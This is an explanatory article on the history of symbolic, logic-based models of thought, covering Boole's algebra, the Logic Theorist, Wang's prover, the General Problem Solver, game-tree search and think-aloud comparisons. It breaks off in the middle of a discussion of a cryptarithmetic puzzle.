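# Why logic-based models of thought succeeded at problem solving and games but failed at perception, causal learning and language

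## What did it mean to model thought as logic?

A logic-based model of thought describes thinking as applying exact rules to symbols. These models shaped cognitive science, the study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and philosophers, from its beginnings in the 1950s until rival approaches gained ground in the 1980s. Researchers usually wrote the models as computer programs, which did well at tasks many adults find hard, such as proving theorems, solving puzzles, doing algebra and playing chess. The programs did badly at tasks small children manage without instruction, such as recognising a cup on a cluttered table, picking words out of speech, working out what made a toy light up, and learning a first language.

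In Brain Inspired's *BI 233 Tom Griffiths* (2026), a podcast interview about his history of the field, the Princeton psychologist and computer scientist Tom Griffiths argued that the successes of logic-based models all fit one scheme, which is to start with things known to be true and follow rules to reach what must also be true. Seeing and learning a language do not fit this scheme, on his account, because the information a person receives leaves more than one answer possible. Judging that account requires knowing what deduction is and how people came to think that a mind might work by deduction.

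### Deduction and induction

Deduction is inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Aristotle studied it through the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. For example, all whales are mammals; all mammals breathe air; therefore all whales breathe air. We can see that the conclusion follows without knowing anything about whales, because the same pattern works for any three classes. A second pattern, *modus ponens*, works on whole statements: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. For example, if the animal in the bay is a whale, then it breathes air; it is a whale; therefore it breathes air.

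A valid argument guarantees its conclusion because its premises rule out every possibility in which the conclusion is false. On the podcast Mindscape, Griffiths described logic in terms of the possible worlds a person might be in. Two statements, P and Q, allow four such worlds: both are true, only P is, only Q is, or neither is. The premise "if P then Q" rules out the world in which P is true and Q is false. The premise P rules out the two worlds in which P is false. Only the world in which both are true remains, so Q must be true. New information can overturn this conclusion only by showing that a premise was false.

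Induction is inference to a conclusion that the evidence supports but does not guarantee. A biologist who has examined five hundred whales and found every one of them warm-blooded concludes that all whales are. A lookout who sees a spout of vapour on the horizon concludes that there is a whale beneath it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the lookout's inference, from an event to its explanation, a name of its own: abduction. Griffiths counts both as induction, since in both cases every observation could be correct and the conclusion still false. (The "mathematical induction" of school proofs is, despite its name, a form of deduction.)

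### Boole's algebra

Aristotle's successors mostly catalogued the valid forms of argument. Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher who also built mechanical calculators, hoped to replace the catalogue with arithmetic so that a machine could do the reasoning. In unpublished notes that Griffiths describes, he assigned numbers to terms and used division to test whether one class contained another. For example, if "human" is 6 and "animal" is 2, then all humans are animals because 2 divides 6 exactly. The scheme worked for some of Aristotle's syllogisms, but Leibniz never got it to work for all of them.

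George Boole, an English schoolmaster who became a professor of mathematics in Cork, found an algebra that did. In 1847 he wrote that the validity of an analysis using symbols depends "solely upon the laws of their combination", whatever the symbols stand for (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*). He worked this out at length in *The Laws of Thought* (1854), where a letter stands for a class of things. If x is the class of white things and y the class of sheep, then xy is the class of white sheep. Order makes no difference, so xy = yx, as with numbers. Repetition adds nothing, because "good, good men" are simply good men, so xx = x, or x² = x. Among numbers, only 0 and 1 obey that last law, and Boole concluded that the algebra of logic has the same laws as an algebra of numbers in which the only values are 0 and 1. He read 1 as the class of everything and 0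 as the class of nothing, which makes 1 − x the class of things that are not x.

A syllogism then becomes a short calculation. "All x are y" means that nothing is both x and not y:

x(1 − y) = 0, which rearranges to x = xy.

"All y are z" becomes, in the same way:

y(1 − z) = 0, which rearranges to y = yz.

Substituting yz for y in the first result gives x = xyz. Since xy = x, this simplifies to x = xz, or x(1 − z) = 0, which means that all x are z. This is the argument above, with x standing for whales, y for mammals and z for air-breathers, and every step can be done without thinking about whales.

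Boole wanted one method for every valid syllogism. He gave one in his chapter on Aristotle but left out most of the algebra. Burris (2023) supplies it in *Boole's Chapter XV*, starting from two equations in seven variables. Boole did not think all reasoning was syllogistic. He remarked that modus ponens does not seem to be a syllogism, since it contains only two terms and a syllogism needs three.

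Boole also devoted six chapters, more than a third of his book, to probability, which he defined as "expectation founded upon partial knowledge". He held that the laws of nature are only probable conclusions, which experience can make more certain but never fully certain. He also saw that observations often fail to settle a question. In those cases, his general solution contained undetermined constants, and a reasoner who wanted a definite answer had to add a hypothesis that the data could not verify exactly. The first cognitive scientists took far more from Boole's logic than from his work on probability.

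### Following rules without knowing what they mean

Boole's algebra is close to what logicians now call a formal system: a set of symbols, starting arrangements and permitted moves that a person or machine can use without knowing what the symbols mean. Chess is the usual example. The Open University's *Formal systems* points out that a knight could be a piece of broccoli or a pattern of voltages without changing the game, because only the rules for using it make it a knight. The pieces and positions must also be digital, meaning each clearly belongs to one type or another, so no chess piece is partly a knight and partly a bishop.

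Chess moves are about nothing outside the game. What interested logicians was a system whose moves, read in the right way, turn truths into other truths. *The Sources of Certainty* gives a small example in binary notation, which writes every number with the digits 0 and 1. An upward arrow to the right of a number stands for adding one. These rules are enough to run such a system:

- Replace 0↑ with 1.
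- Replace 1↑ with ↑0.
- If ↑ has nothing to its left, replace it with 1.

Applied to 11↑, the second rule gives 1↑0, and applied again it gives ↑00. The last rule then gives 100. Someone who had never heard of numbers could do this by matching shapes, but someone who reads binary will see that it shows 3 + 1 = 4. The result is correct because every rule leaves the value of the whole string unchanged, so the last string must have the same value as the first. The second rule, for example, is the method taught in school of writing 0 and carrying 1. A rule that replaced 1↑ with 11 would be just as easy to follow, but it would give the false result 1 + 1 = 3.

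Modus ponens works the same way. Wherever the page contains a string of the form "if P then Q" and also the string P, one can write down Q. Someone has to check once, by going through the possible worlds, that this form of inference preserves truth. After that, whoever applies it can work from the form of the sentences without considering whether they are true. Griffiths calls this "reducing semantics to syntax", or turning questions of meaning and truth into questions of form. The rules guarantee a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and they cannot supply true premises, so a machine that starts from "all fish are mammals" will reach false conclusions through valid steps.

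In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and that can carry out any computation a modern computer can. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons, each of which either fires or does not, could compute any logical function. These results suggested that a machine could follow the rules of logic, and that perhaps something like a brain could too.

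### Why psychologists welcomed programs

American psychology in those years had little use for the idea. Its dominant school, behaviourism, founded by John Watson and later championed by B. F. Skinner, sought a science of observable behaviour and rejected explanations that appealed to inner states. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* notes that some behaviourists made exceptions. Clark Hull allowed unobservable quantities such as drive into his equations, and Edward Tolman explained how rats find their way by crediting them with "cognitive maps". Behaviourism had little effect outside the United States, where psychologists such as Frederic Bartlett in Britain and Jean Piaget in Switzerland went on studying memory and thought. But the behaviourists fairly complained that when people tried to explain how someone solves a puzzle, words like "insight" and "reasoning" seemed to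 name the thing that needed explaining.

Programs gave psychologists a reply. To write one, a theorist has to specify every step, because a vague instruction will not run. An experimenter can then compare the program's behaviour with a person's, looking at which problems each solves, the order in which they try things, and where they get stuck. The program's processes are hidden from an onlooker, as a person's are, but nobody thinks they are unphysical. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held that a theory should predict how a problem solver will perform on specified tasks, explain the processes and mechanisms involved, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany them.

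Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had by then written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. Newell and Simon presented it on 11 September 1956 at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the same symposium, the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke about grammars as systems of rules, and the psychologist George Miller spoke about the limit of roughly seven items on immediate memory. Miller later called that day the birthday of cognitive science.

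In 1976, Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* argued that two rival approaches, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology (a German school that stressed organised wholes in perception and thought), had not shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This was a strong criticism, but a theory that meets it may still be wrong about how people think. A program that solves a problem proves that its method can solve it, but showing that people use the same method takes separate evidence.

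### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon's 1976 paper defines a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, expressions built from those symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. Two further conditions distinguish such a system from a game with meaningless tokens. An expression can *designate* an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate one of the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out. Newell and Simon call this *interpretation*. Ordinary general-purpose computers come very close to meeting the definition.

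The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon used "general" to mean the range of human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can become generally intelligent if it is organised further in the right way. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

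An intelligent machine that worked without symbols would refute the claim of necessity but not the claim of sufficiency. Sufficiency is much harder to refute, because a failed program rules out only one way of organising symbols. Newell and Simon accepted that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could decide it. They looked to artificial intelligence for evidence of sufficiency and to psychology for evidence of necessity.

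In 1976 they thought the evidence increasingly supported their hypothesis. They listed what researchers were already building, including programs that handled natural language, interpreted visual scenes and understood speech, and wrote that if the hypothesis had limits, "they have not yet become apparent". Progress seemed to them to depend mainly on how much effort researchers made.

The hypothesis is also broader than the idea that thinking is deduction. A physical symbol system can follow any rules that someone can write down exactly, including rules for guessing. Griffiths notes that a computer can apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, as mechanically as any other rule; the hard part is deciding what probabilities to give it. So if deduction is the wrong tool for perception, that counts against one use of symbols, but not necessarily against symbol systems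 in general.

### Two camps

Newell and Simon often share the label "symbolic AI" with John McCarthy, the computer scientist who created the programming language LISP, but their aims differed from his. In his late-1950s paper *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy proposed writing a program's knowledge as sentences in formal logic and having the program deduce what to do. His example was a trip to the airport. The program has sentences stating that I am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that I want to be at the airport. From these it derives a plan to walk to the car and drive. McCarthy cared whether the conclusion followed, but not much about whether people reach it in the same way.

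Newell aimed from the autumn of 1955 onward to understand the human mind by simulating it, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). The tool that came to characterize his work with Simon was the production rule, an if-then rule that acts when its condition matches what is in working memory, the small store of things a person has in mind at a given moment. One such rule might be "if the goal is to reach the airport, and the airport is too far to walk to, then make it a goal to find a car." Although it resembles a premise for modus ponens, this rule is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, and following it may not get the person to the airport if the car will not start. Newell and Simon relied on heuristic search, which explores possible sequences of steps using rules of thumb that often work but can fail. The search could fail even when the task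 was to prove a theorem, where a finished proof would be certain.

The two programmes therefore fail in different ways. A system like McCarthy's fails if the right answer does not follow from its sentences, or follows only after a hopelessly long derivation. A simulation like Newell and Simon's fails if it solves problems as no person does, which includes getting everything right where people make mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took one of the positions in between, arguing in 1975 that people think in an inner language with its own words and sentences. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Rescorla, 2019) gives the example of a thinker who infers the mental sentence "Moby Dick is a mammal" from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". Fodor's view combines McCarthy's stored sentences with Newell and Simon's ambition to describe real minds.

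### The problem and the procedure

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, drew a distinction that helps separate these projects. His computational level describes what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. His algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. A third level describes the physical parts, such as neurons or silicon. For example, a child who counts on her fingers and an adult who carries the one use different procedures to add 27 and 15, but the correct answer is 42 either way. A child who forgets to carry and answers 32 has used a faulty procedure, which is not evidence against arithmetic.

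Boole's laws make most sense at the computational level. He thought they did not need many observations to support them, because anyone can see from a single example that a valid form of argument is valid. The laws gave him a standard for good reasoning but did not explain how people actually reason, which, according to Griffiths, became a problem for cognitive scientists in the twentieth century. Newell and Simon worked mainly at the algorithmic level, where a person's errors and hesitations are evidence of how the person reasons.

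Marr's distinction also separates two reasons why a logic-based model, such as one of vision, might fail. Its procedure might be poor, because rules are missing or the search takes too long, and better programming or a faster computer could fix that. Or seeing might not be a deductive problem. The image would then be consistent with several scenes, and even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time could not deduce which one was correct.

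## How did rule-following programs prove theorems and play games?

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked on the opening chapters on propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". Before turning to logic, Newell had started on a chess program, and in October 1955 he, Simon and Shaw decided to try geometry. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that they soon switched to logic because a geometry program would have had to simulate diagrams and visual perception.

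### Axioms and rules

The program started with the five axioms of *Principia*:

- (p or p) implies p
- q implies (p or q)
- (p or q) implies (q or p)
- (p or (q or r)) implies (q or (p or r))
- (q implies r) implies ((p or q) implies (p or r))

It also had a definition, which makes "p implies q" shorthand for "not-p or q". Four rules of inference allowed it to write down new lines:

- **Substitution:** put any expression in place of a variable, provided the same expression goes in everywhere that variable occurs.
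- **Replacement:** exchange an expression for its definition, or the other way round.
- **Detachment:** given A and "A implies B", write down B. This is modus ponens under another name.
- **Chaining:** given "a implies b" and "b implies c", write down "a implies c".

Substitution and replacement are enough to prove Theorem 2.01, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". Substituting not-p for p in the first axiom gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". The definition of "implies" makes "not-p or not-p" the same as "p implies not-p", and replacing the first with the second gives the theorem.

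The hard part of a proof is picking the right axiom and substitution, and the rules do not help with that. They determine which lines one may write, as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and at any point a great many lines are legal. If a prover had only ten options at each step, a six-step proof would be one of a million possible sequences, and a twelve-step proof one of a trillion. Researchers call this growth a combinatorial explosion, and every program in this section had to cope with it.

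### Working backwards from the goal

The Logic Theorist began with the theorem it had to prove and worked back towards the axioms. It tried four methods in a fixed order. The substitution method looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the goal after substitutions and replacements. If that failed, the detachment method looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B matched the goal, and made A a new problem to solve. The two chaining methods worked on goals of the form "A implies C". One looked for a known theorem "A implies B" and made "B implies C" the new problem, while the other looked for "B implies C" and made "A implies B" the new problem. The program kept a list of new problems and could apply all its methods to each, which could produce further subproblems.

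Newell and colleagues traced the program's attempt to prove "p implies p", with "p implies (p or p)" already in memory as a theorem:

1. Substitution fails, because the program finds no similar theorem to substitute into.
2. Detachment turns up "p implies (p implies p)", which follows from the second axiom. To get "p implies p" from this, the program would have to prove p by itself. Since p could be any statement, true or false, this subproblem is hopeless.
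3. Forward chaining finds "p implies (p or p)". What remains to prove is "(p or p) implies p".
4. Substitution finds that this is the first axiom, and the proof is complete.

Two features kept the search small. Before trying a substitution, the program computed a rough description of the goal (its number of levels, distinct variables and places for variables) and considered only theorems with a similar description. This cut the candidates to about a tenth of the list. The program also used the goal to choose the substitution. For instance, if the goal is "r implies (r or r)" and the theorem is "p implies (q or p)", comparing their first letters shows that r has to replace p. Neither feature guaranteed success, and the similarity test could exclude the theorem that was needed.

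### What it proved

Before the program ran on a computer, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acted out its parts by hand. It produced its first proof by machine in August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC. In the main experiment, the program attempted the first 52 theorems of *Principia*'s second chapter in order and proved 38 of them. Newell and colleagues reported that about half the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others took one to five minutes. A few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time required rose sharply with each additional step in a proof.

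The program relied heavily on earlier theorems in its memory to prove new ones. Theorem 2.12 states that p implies not-not-p. With the earlier theorems available, the program proved it in one step, in about ten seconds. When the experimenters removed those theorems and left only the axioms, it found no proof. They then restored only Theorem 2.03, which states that if p implies not-q, then q implies not-p, and the program found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

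Extra theorems could also slow the program down. It took about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because it explored so many dead ends, but about 15 minutes when it had only the axioms and Theorem 2.16. Each stored theorem can shorten a proof, but it also adds subproblems that may lead nowhere.

The figure of 38 has held up fairly well. Moews repaired the program that Newell and Simon published in 1956, which no computer had ever run, and the repaired program proved 40 of the same 52 theorems. A 1963 version proved 33, plus two doubtful cases. One of these was Theorem 2.13, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had shown the program could not prove. The 1963 version derived it using a faulty chaining rule, which is sound for "or" and "implies" but not for every connective. The theorem is true, and this particular step happened to be sound.

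The program's best-known proof was of Theorem 2.85, which comes after the first 52. It was shorter than the proof in *Principia*, and when Simon showed it to Russell, Russell "responded with delight". The theorem states that if (p or q) implies (p or r), then either p is true or q implies r. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt points out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011) that this is easy to check by cases. If p is true, the conclusion is true. If p is false, the premise and the conclusion both reduce to "q implies r". Whitehead and Russell needed six steps because they had to derive the theorem from their axioms.

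### Wang's program

Newell, Shaw and Simon argued that the Logic Theorist succeeded because it searched selectively. The main alternative they had devised, which they called the British Museum algorithm, was to generate every possible proof until the right one appeared. They estimated that this would take hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems their program proved in minutes.

The logician Hao Wang thought this was a poor choice of comparison. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he reported that a program he wrote for an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958 had proved all of the roughly 220 theorems in *Principia*'s first five chapters. The calculation took less than three minutes, or 37 minutes including the time to read the input and print the proofs. Theorem 2.45, which had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, took Wang's program about three seconds, nearly all of it for input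 and printing. The IBM 704 was faster than the Logic Theorist's computer, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

Wang drew on a method that the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had developed in the 1930s. He wrote two lists of statements with an arrow between them. Such a line holds unless there is some possible world in which everything on the left is true and everything on the right is false. The program in effect tries to describe such a world, by taking the statements apart one connective at a time. Theorem 2.45 states that not-(p or q) implies not-p, and its proof has four lines:

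```
1.   not-(p or q)  →  not-p
2.                 →  not-p, (p or q)
3.              p  →  (p or q)
4.              p  →  p, q
```

Line 2 moves (p or q) to the right without its "not", because not-(p or q) is true only if (p or q) is false. Line 3 moves p to the left, because not-p is false only if p is true. Line 4 lists p and q separately, because (p or q) is false only if both are false. Now p would have to be both true and false. No possible world is like that, so the theorem has no counterexample.

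At each step, the program finds the leftmost connective and applies the one rule for it, so it never has to choose what to do next. Each rule removes a connective, so the process always ends. If the original statement is not a theorem, the last lines show a counterexample. The Logic Theorist's detachment method is much less constrained. To prove B, it has to find a suitable A, and nothing in B determines what A should be, which is how the Logic Theorist came to try to prove the bare statement p.

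Proofs in Wang's method can also grow exponentially. Some connectives split a line in two, since "p or q" on the left could be true because of p or because of q. Wang gave an example with thirteen occurrences of "if and only if", each of which doubles the number of branches. Its complete proof has 2¹⁴ − 1 lines, or about 16,000, and he estimated that printing it would take five hours.

### Engineering and psychology

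Wang compared heuristic search to using a butcher's knife on a chicken, and added that Newell, Shaw and Simon "failed even to kill the chicken". If the aim was to prove these theorems by machine, he was right. His method was faster than theirs and would prove any such theorem unless the computer ran out of time or space. They also could not argue that only heuristics could produce proofs in the style of *Principia*. The logician Martin Davis observes in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001) that Emil Post had in effect shown in 1921 how to convert a truth-table check into a *Principia* proof.

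However, Wang's result depended on a part of logic in which a guaranteed method exists and usually runs quickly. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide every case once statements contain "all" and "some". Wang thought partial strategies deserved a proper trial on such statements. In 1965 Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference designed for machines. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) credits resolution with halting the early tradition of imitating human mathematicians. But resolution could produce many thousands of lines without reaching a proof, as Davis notes, so researchers had to work out which steps to try first. Davis also thinks the Logic Theorist's lasting influence was on later theorem provers, many of which used its chaining and subproblems.

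The Logic Theorist was also a theory of how people solve problems. Pratt describes Newell and Simon as asking how people might solve the problems Whitehead and Russell had set themselves, which meant keeping to the same axioms. A faster method does not count against such a theory, just as we learn nothing about how schoolchildren multiply from the fact that a pocket calculator does it faster. A critic of the Logic Theorist as a model of thought would have to show that people do not reason heuristically, or that they use different heuristics.

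Wang's program did weaken one of the psychological arguments, though. In 1958 Newell and colleagues had treated their own program's success as strong evidence for their theory, partly because nobody had specified another practical mechanism that could do the same task. Wang's program was such a mechanism, so the case for the theory then had to rest on the details of how people solve problems. Newell and colleagues had believed that only a program with many human processes would be practical, but they had built theirs to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data from human subjects. They then studied people working on logic problems and added a strategy they had observed, called means-ends analysis, to later versions.

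### The General Problem Solver

Means-ends analysis became the core of the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, written with Shaw, separated the method for solving problems from the facts about any particular problem. For each kind of problem, a programmer had to supply the possible situations, the permitted moves, the important kinds of difference between situations, and a table showing which moves could reduce which differences. The program then followed a cycle:

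1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find the most important difference.
2. Choose a move that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the move is legal, make it. If it is not, make it a subgoal to reach a situation in which it is legal, and start the cycle again on that subgoal.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. Three disks, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them to peg C, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The most important difference here is the position of the largest disk that is not yet in place. Ruiz and Newell describe the resulting strategy as setting a goal to move that disk to its destination, then subgoals to move whatever is blocking it.

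At the start, then, the goal is to move the large disk from A to C. The other two disks are on top of it, and C has to be empty to receive it, so both must go to B. The medium disk must get to B first, but the small disk is on top of it. The small disk cannot go to B without blocking the medium one, so it goes to C. Only now does anything move:

| Move | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| 1. Small to C | Frees the medium disk |
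| 2. Medium to B | Frees the large disk |
| 3. Small to B | Clears peg C |
| 4. Large to C | Puts the large disk in place |
| 5. Small to A | Frees the medium disk |
| 6. Medium to C | Puts the medium disk in place |
| 7. Small to C | Completes the pile |

Move 3 takes a disk off the goal peg. A program that only maximized the number of disks on C would not make this move. Means-ends analysis does, because it ranks the large disk's position above the small one's. Its success here depends largely on ranking the differences well, and in the early versions a person did the ranking.

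Good subgoals remove the need for search in this puzzle, but they do not shorten the solution. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so five disks take 31 moves and twenty take more than a million.

### Looking ahead in a game

Unlike someone solving a puzzle, a chess player has to plan for an opponent who will choose whichever reply is worst for her. The standard method is minimax, which assumes that each side will make its best move. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores each final position, and works back to the present. It takes the highest available score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

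If a game is very small, you can print its full tree. In one such game, two players start with four counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A win for you scores +1 and a loss −1.

```
4 counters, your turn
├─ take 1 → 3 counters, opponent's turn
│   ├─ take 1 → 2 counters: you take both and win     (+1)
│   └─ take 2 → 1 counter:  you take it and win       (+1)
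└─ take 2 → 2 counters, opponent's turn
    ├─ take 1 → 1 counter:  you take it and win       (+1)
    └─ take 2 → 0 counters: opponent has won          (−1)
```

If you take one counter, both of the opponent's replies are worth +1, so your move is worth +1. If you take two, the opponent will choose a reply worth −1. You can therefore deduce from the rules that taking one is the better move and guarantees a win if you keep playing correctly.

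Chess has a tree like this too, but it is too large to draw. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side creates about a thousand possibilities. For a game of forty moves by each side, that makes 10¹²⁰ possible games. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

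Shannon proposed that the program look only a few moves ahead and then estimate which side is ahead, using a formula now called an evaluation function. His example formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more weak pawn than Black, and 35 legal moves to Black's 25. White's advantage is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points.

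Minimax treats these scores as it treated the wins and losses in the counter game, but the result is no longer a deduction about who will win. It is only as good as the estimates, which can be badly wrong. If the search stops just after White's queen has captured a defended pawn, the formula shows White a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Shannon recognized this problem and suggested that a program should follow exchanges to their end before scoring, and spend its time on the more promising moves.

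### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can also save a great deal of work without any risk of changing its answer. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function gives these scores from White's point of view:

```
White to move
├─ move A → Black's replies score  +4  +7  +5    worth +4
├─ move B → Black's replies score  +2  +9  +6    worth +2
└─ move C → Black's replies score  +8  +6  +3    worth +3
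```

Working from left to right, the program finds that move A is worth +4. It then looks at Black's first reply to move B, which scores +2. Black can now hold White to +2 or less after move B, whatever the other two replies score, so the program can reject B without looking at them. Move C takes longer to reject because only the last reply shows that it is worse than A. The program has scored seven of the nine positions and chosen the same move it would have chosen after scoring all nine. This technique is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two limits the program tracks: the score White can already guarantee and the score Black can already hold White to.

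If the program had looked at Black's +3 reply to move C first, it would have scored only five positions. Order matters a great deal in larger trees. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975), worked out the best possible case. With b moves in every position and an even search depth of d, counting each side's move separately, full minimax scores bᵈ final positions and perfectly ordered alpha-beta scores 2b^(d/2) − 1. For chess, with b = 30 and a computer that scores a million positions a second, the difference is enormous:

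| Depth | Positions, full minimax | Time | Positions, ideal alpha-beta | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | under 0.001 seconds | 59 | under 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds | 1,799 | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes | 53,999 | 0.05 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | 8 days | 1.6 million | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years | 49 million | 49 seconds |
| 12 | 531 quadrillion | 17,000 years | 1.5 billion | 24 minutes |

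At best, pruning lets a program search about twice as far ahead with the same effort. The number of positions still grows exponentially. Perfect move ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, so a real program uses heuristics to estimate which moves are likely to be good. These heuristics affect the speed of the search but not its result.

### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon chose the numbers in his evaluation function by hand, but Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that adjusted its own numbers. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) dates the program to a couple of years before the Logic Theorist. He notes that Samuel wanted to build a good checkers player, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to model human thought.

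In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described an evaluation function that added up sixteen features of a position, chosen from a list of 38, each multiplied by a weight. The program scored a position directly, then again by searching ahead and working back with minimax. The second score was usually more reliable because it took account of the next few moves. If the two scores differed, the program changed the weights to bring its direct estimate closer to the search result. It did this while playing against a copy of itself with fixed weights. When the learning copy won, its weights replaced those of the other copy.

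Training the program on its own estimates could have failed, because if every weight were zero, the two scores would always agree and the program would have learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight for having more pieces than the opponent, which gave the program a fixed goal. He reported that after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. The search still followed the rules of checkers exactly, but learning improved the program's estimates of positions it could not search to the end.

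### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine had 480 chips designed for chess and examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. In three minutes it could search every line about twelve moves deep, counting each side's move separately, and it followed forcing lines much further.

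Deep Blue needed alpha-beta pruning as well as speed. With 30 moves in each position, full minimax to a depth of twelve would have taken it more than 130 years, while ideally ordered alpha-beta would have taken about 12 seconds. Deep Blue took three minutes, which is far closer to the ideal, even with the extra time it spent on forcing lines.

Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and its builders set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. So in most positions Deep Blue chose its move by exact search over a very large number of estimates. In the opening, it could play moves without searching, from a book that grandmasters and its builders had prepared by hand. The knight sacrifice in the decisive sixth game of 1997 was one of these prepared moves. For endings with five or fewer pieces, including the kings, programmers had already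 worked back from checkmate, so Deep Blue could look up whether a position was won, lost or drawn.

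## How closely did the programs match human reasoning, arithmetic and chess?

Newell and Simon meant their programs to work the way people do, whereas Deep Blue could beat Kasparov without thinking as he did. To find out whether they had succeeded, Newell and Simon needed a record of the steps a person takes to reach an answer.

### Thinking aloud

To record how people reasoned, researchers asked them to think aloud. A volunteer works on a problem and says whatever comes to mind, without stopping to explain or justify it. The experimenter records and transcribes the talk, then splits it into short phrases, most of which mention a goal, a possible move or an obstacle. A program working on the same problem can print a record of its own goals and moves, called a trace, which the experimenter can compare with the transcript line by line.

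In 1961 Newell and Simon published such a comparison for the General Problem Solver, the program built around means-ends analysis. A student had to turn the expression "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not-(not-Q and P)", using a sheet of twelve rules for rewriting symbols. Three of the rules mattered in the early part of the transcript:

- **Rule 6:** exchange "A implies B" for "not-A or B", or the other way round.
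- **Rule 7:** exchange "(A or B) and (A or C)" for "A or (B and C)", or the other way round.
- **Rule 8:** from "A and B", keep only A or only B.

The student first considered using rule 8 to remove half the expression, but dropped the idea because it would lose either the P or the Q, and the goal contains both. The program tried each half in turn and rejected rule 8 for the same reason. Both then tried to apply rule 7, which would merge the two Rs. Rule 7 needs "or" where the expression has "implies", so both used rule 6 and reached "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)". Both got stuck there because only one R had a "not".

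This agreement is stronger evidence of similar reasoning than a shared right answer would be, because there is a solution that begins with rule 8, the step both the student and the program had ruled out. But the student applied rule 6 to both halves at once, while the program dealt with each half separately. Newell and Simon suggested that the student might have done the same and reported the two results together, which is possible, but a defender could say this about almost any mismatch. A second difference was harder to explain. To repair the mismatched R, the program applied rule 6 again to the current expression, whereas the student went back and said that rule 6 should have been used only on the left half. The resulting expression is the same, but the student had noticed and corrected a mistake, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to this.

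Transcripts also leave things out, because people can report a thought they are attending to but not a process that ends before they can put it into words. The method therefore works best on slow tasks that people do one step at a time, which are also the tasks that look most like following rules.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* went into more detail about a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

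```
  D O N A L D
+ G E R A L D
-------------
  R O B E R T
```

The solver knows from the start that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters, and someone who checked five a minute without a break would need seven weeks to go through them. Many people finish within ten minutes, because the columns settle most of the letters:

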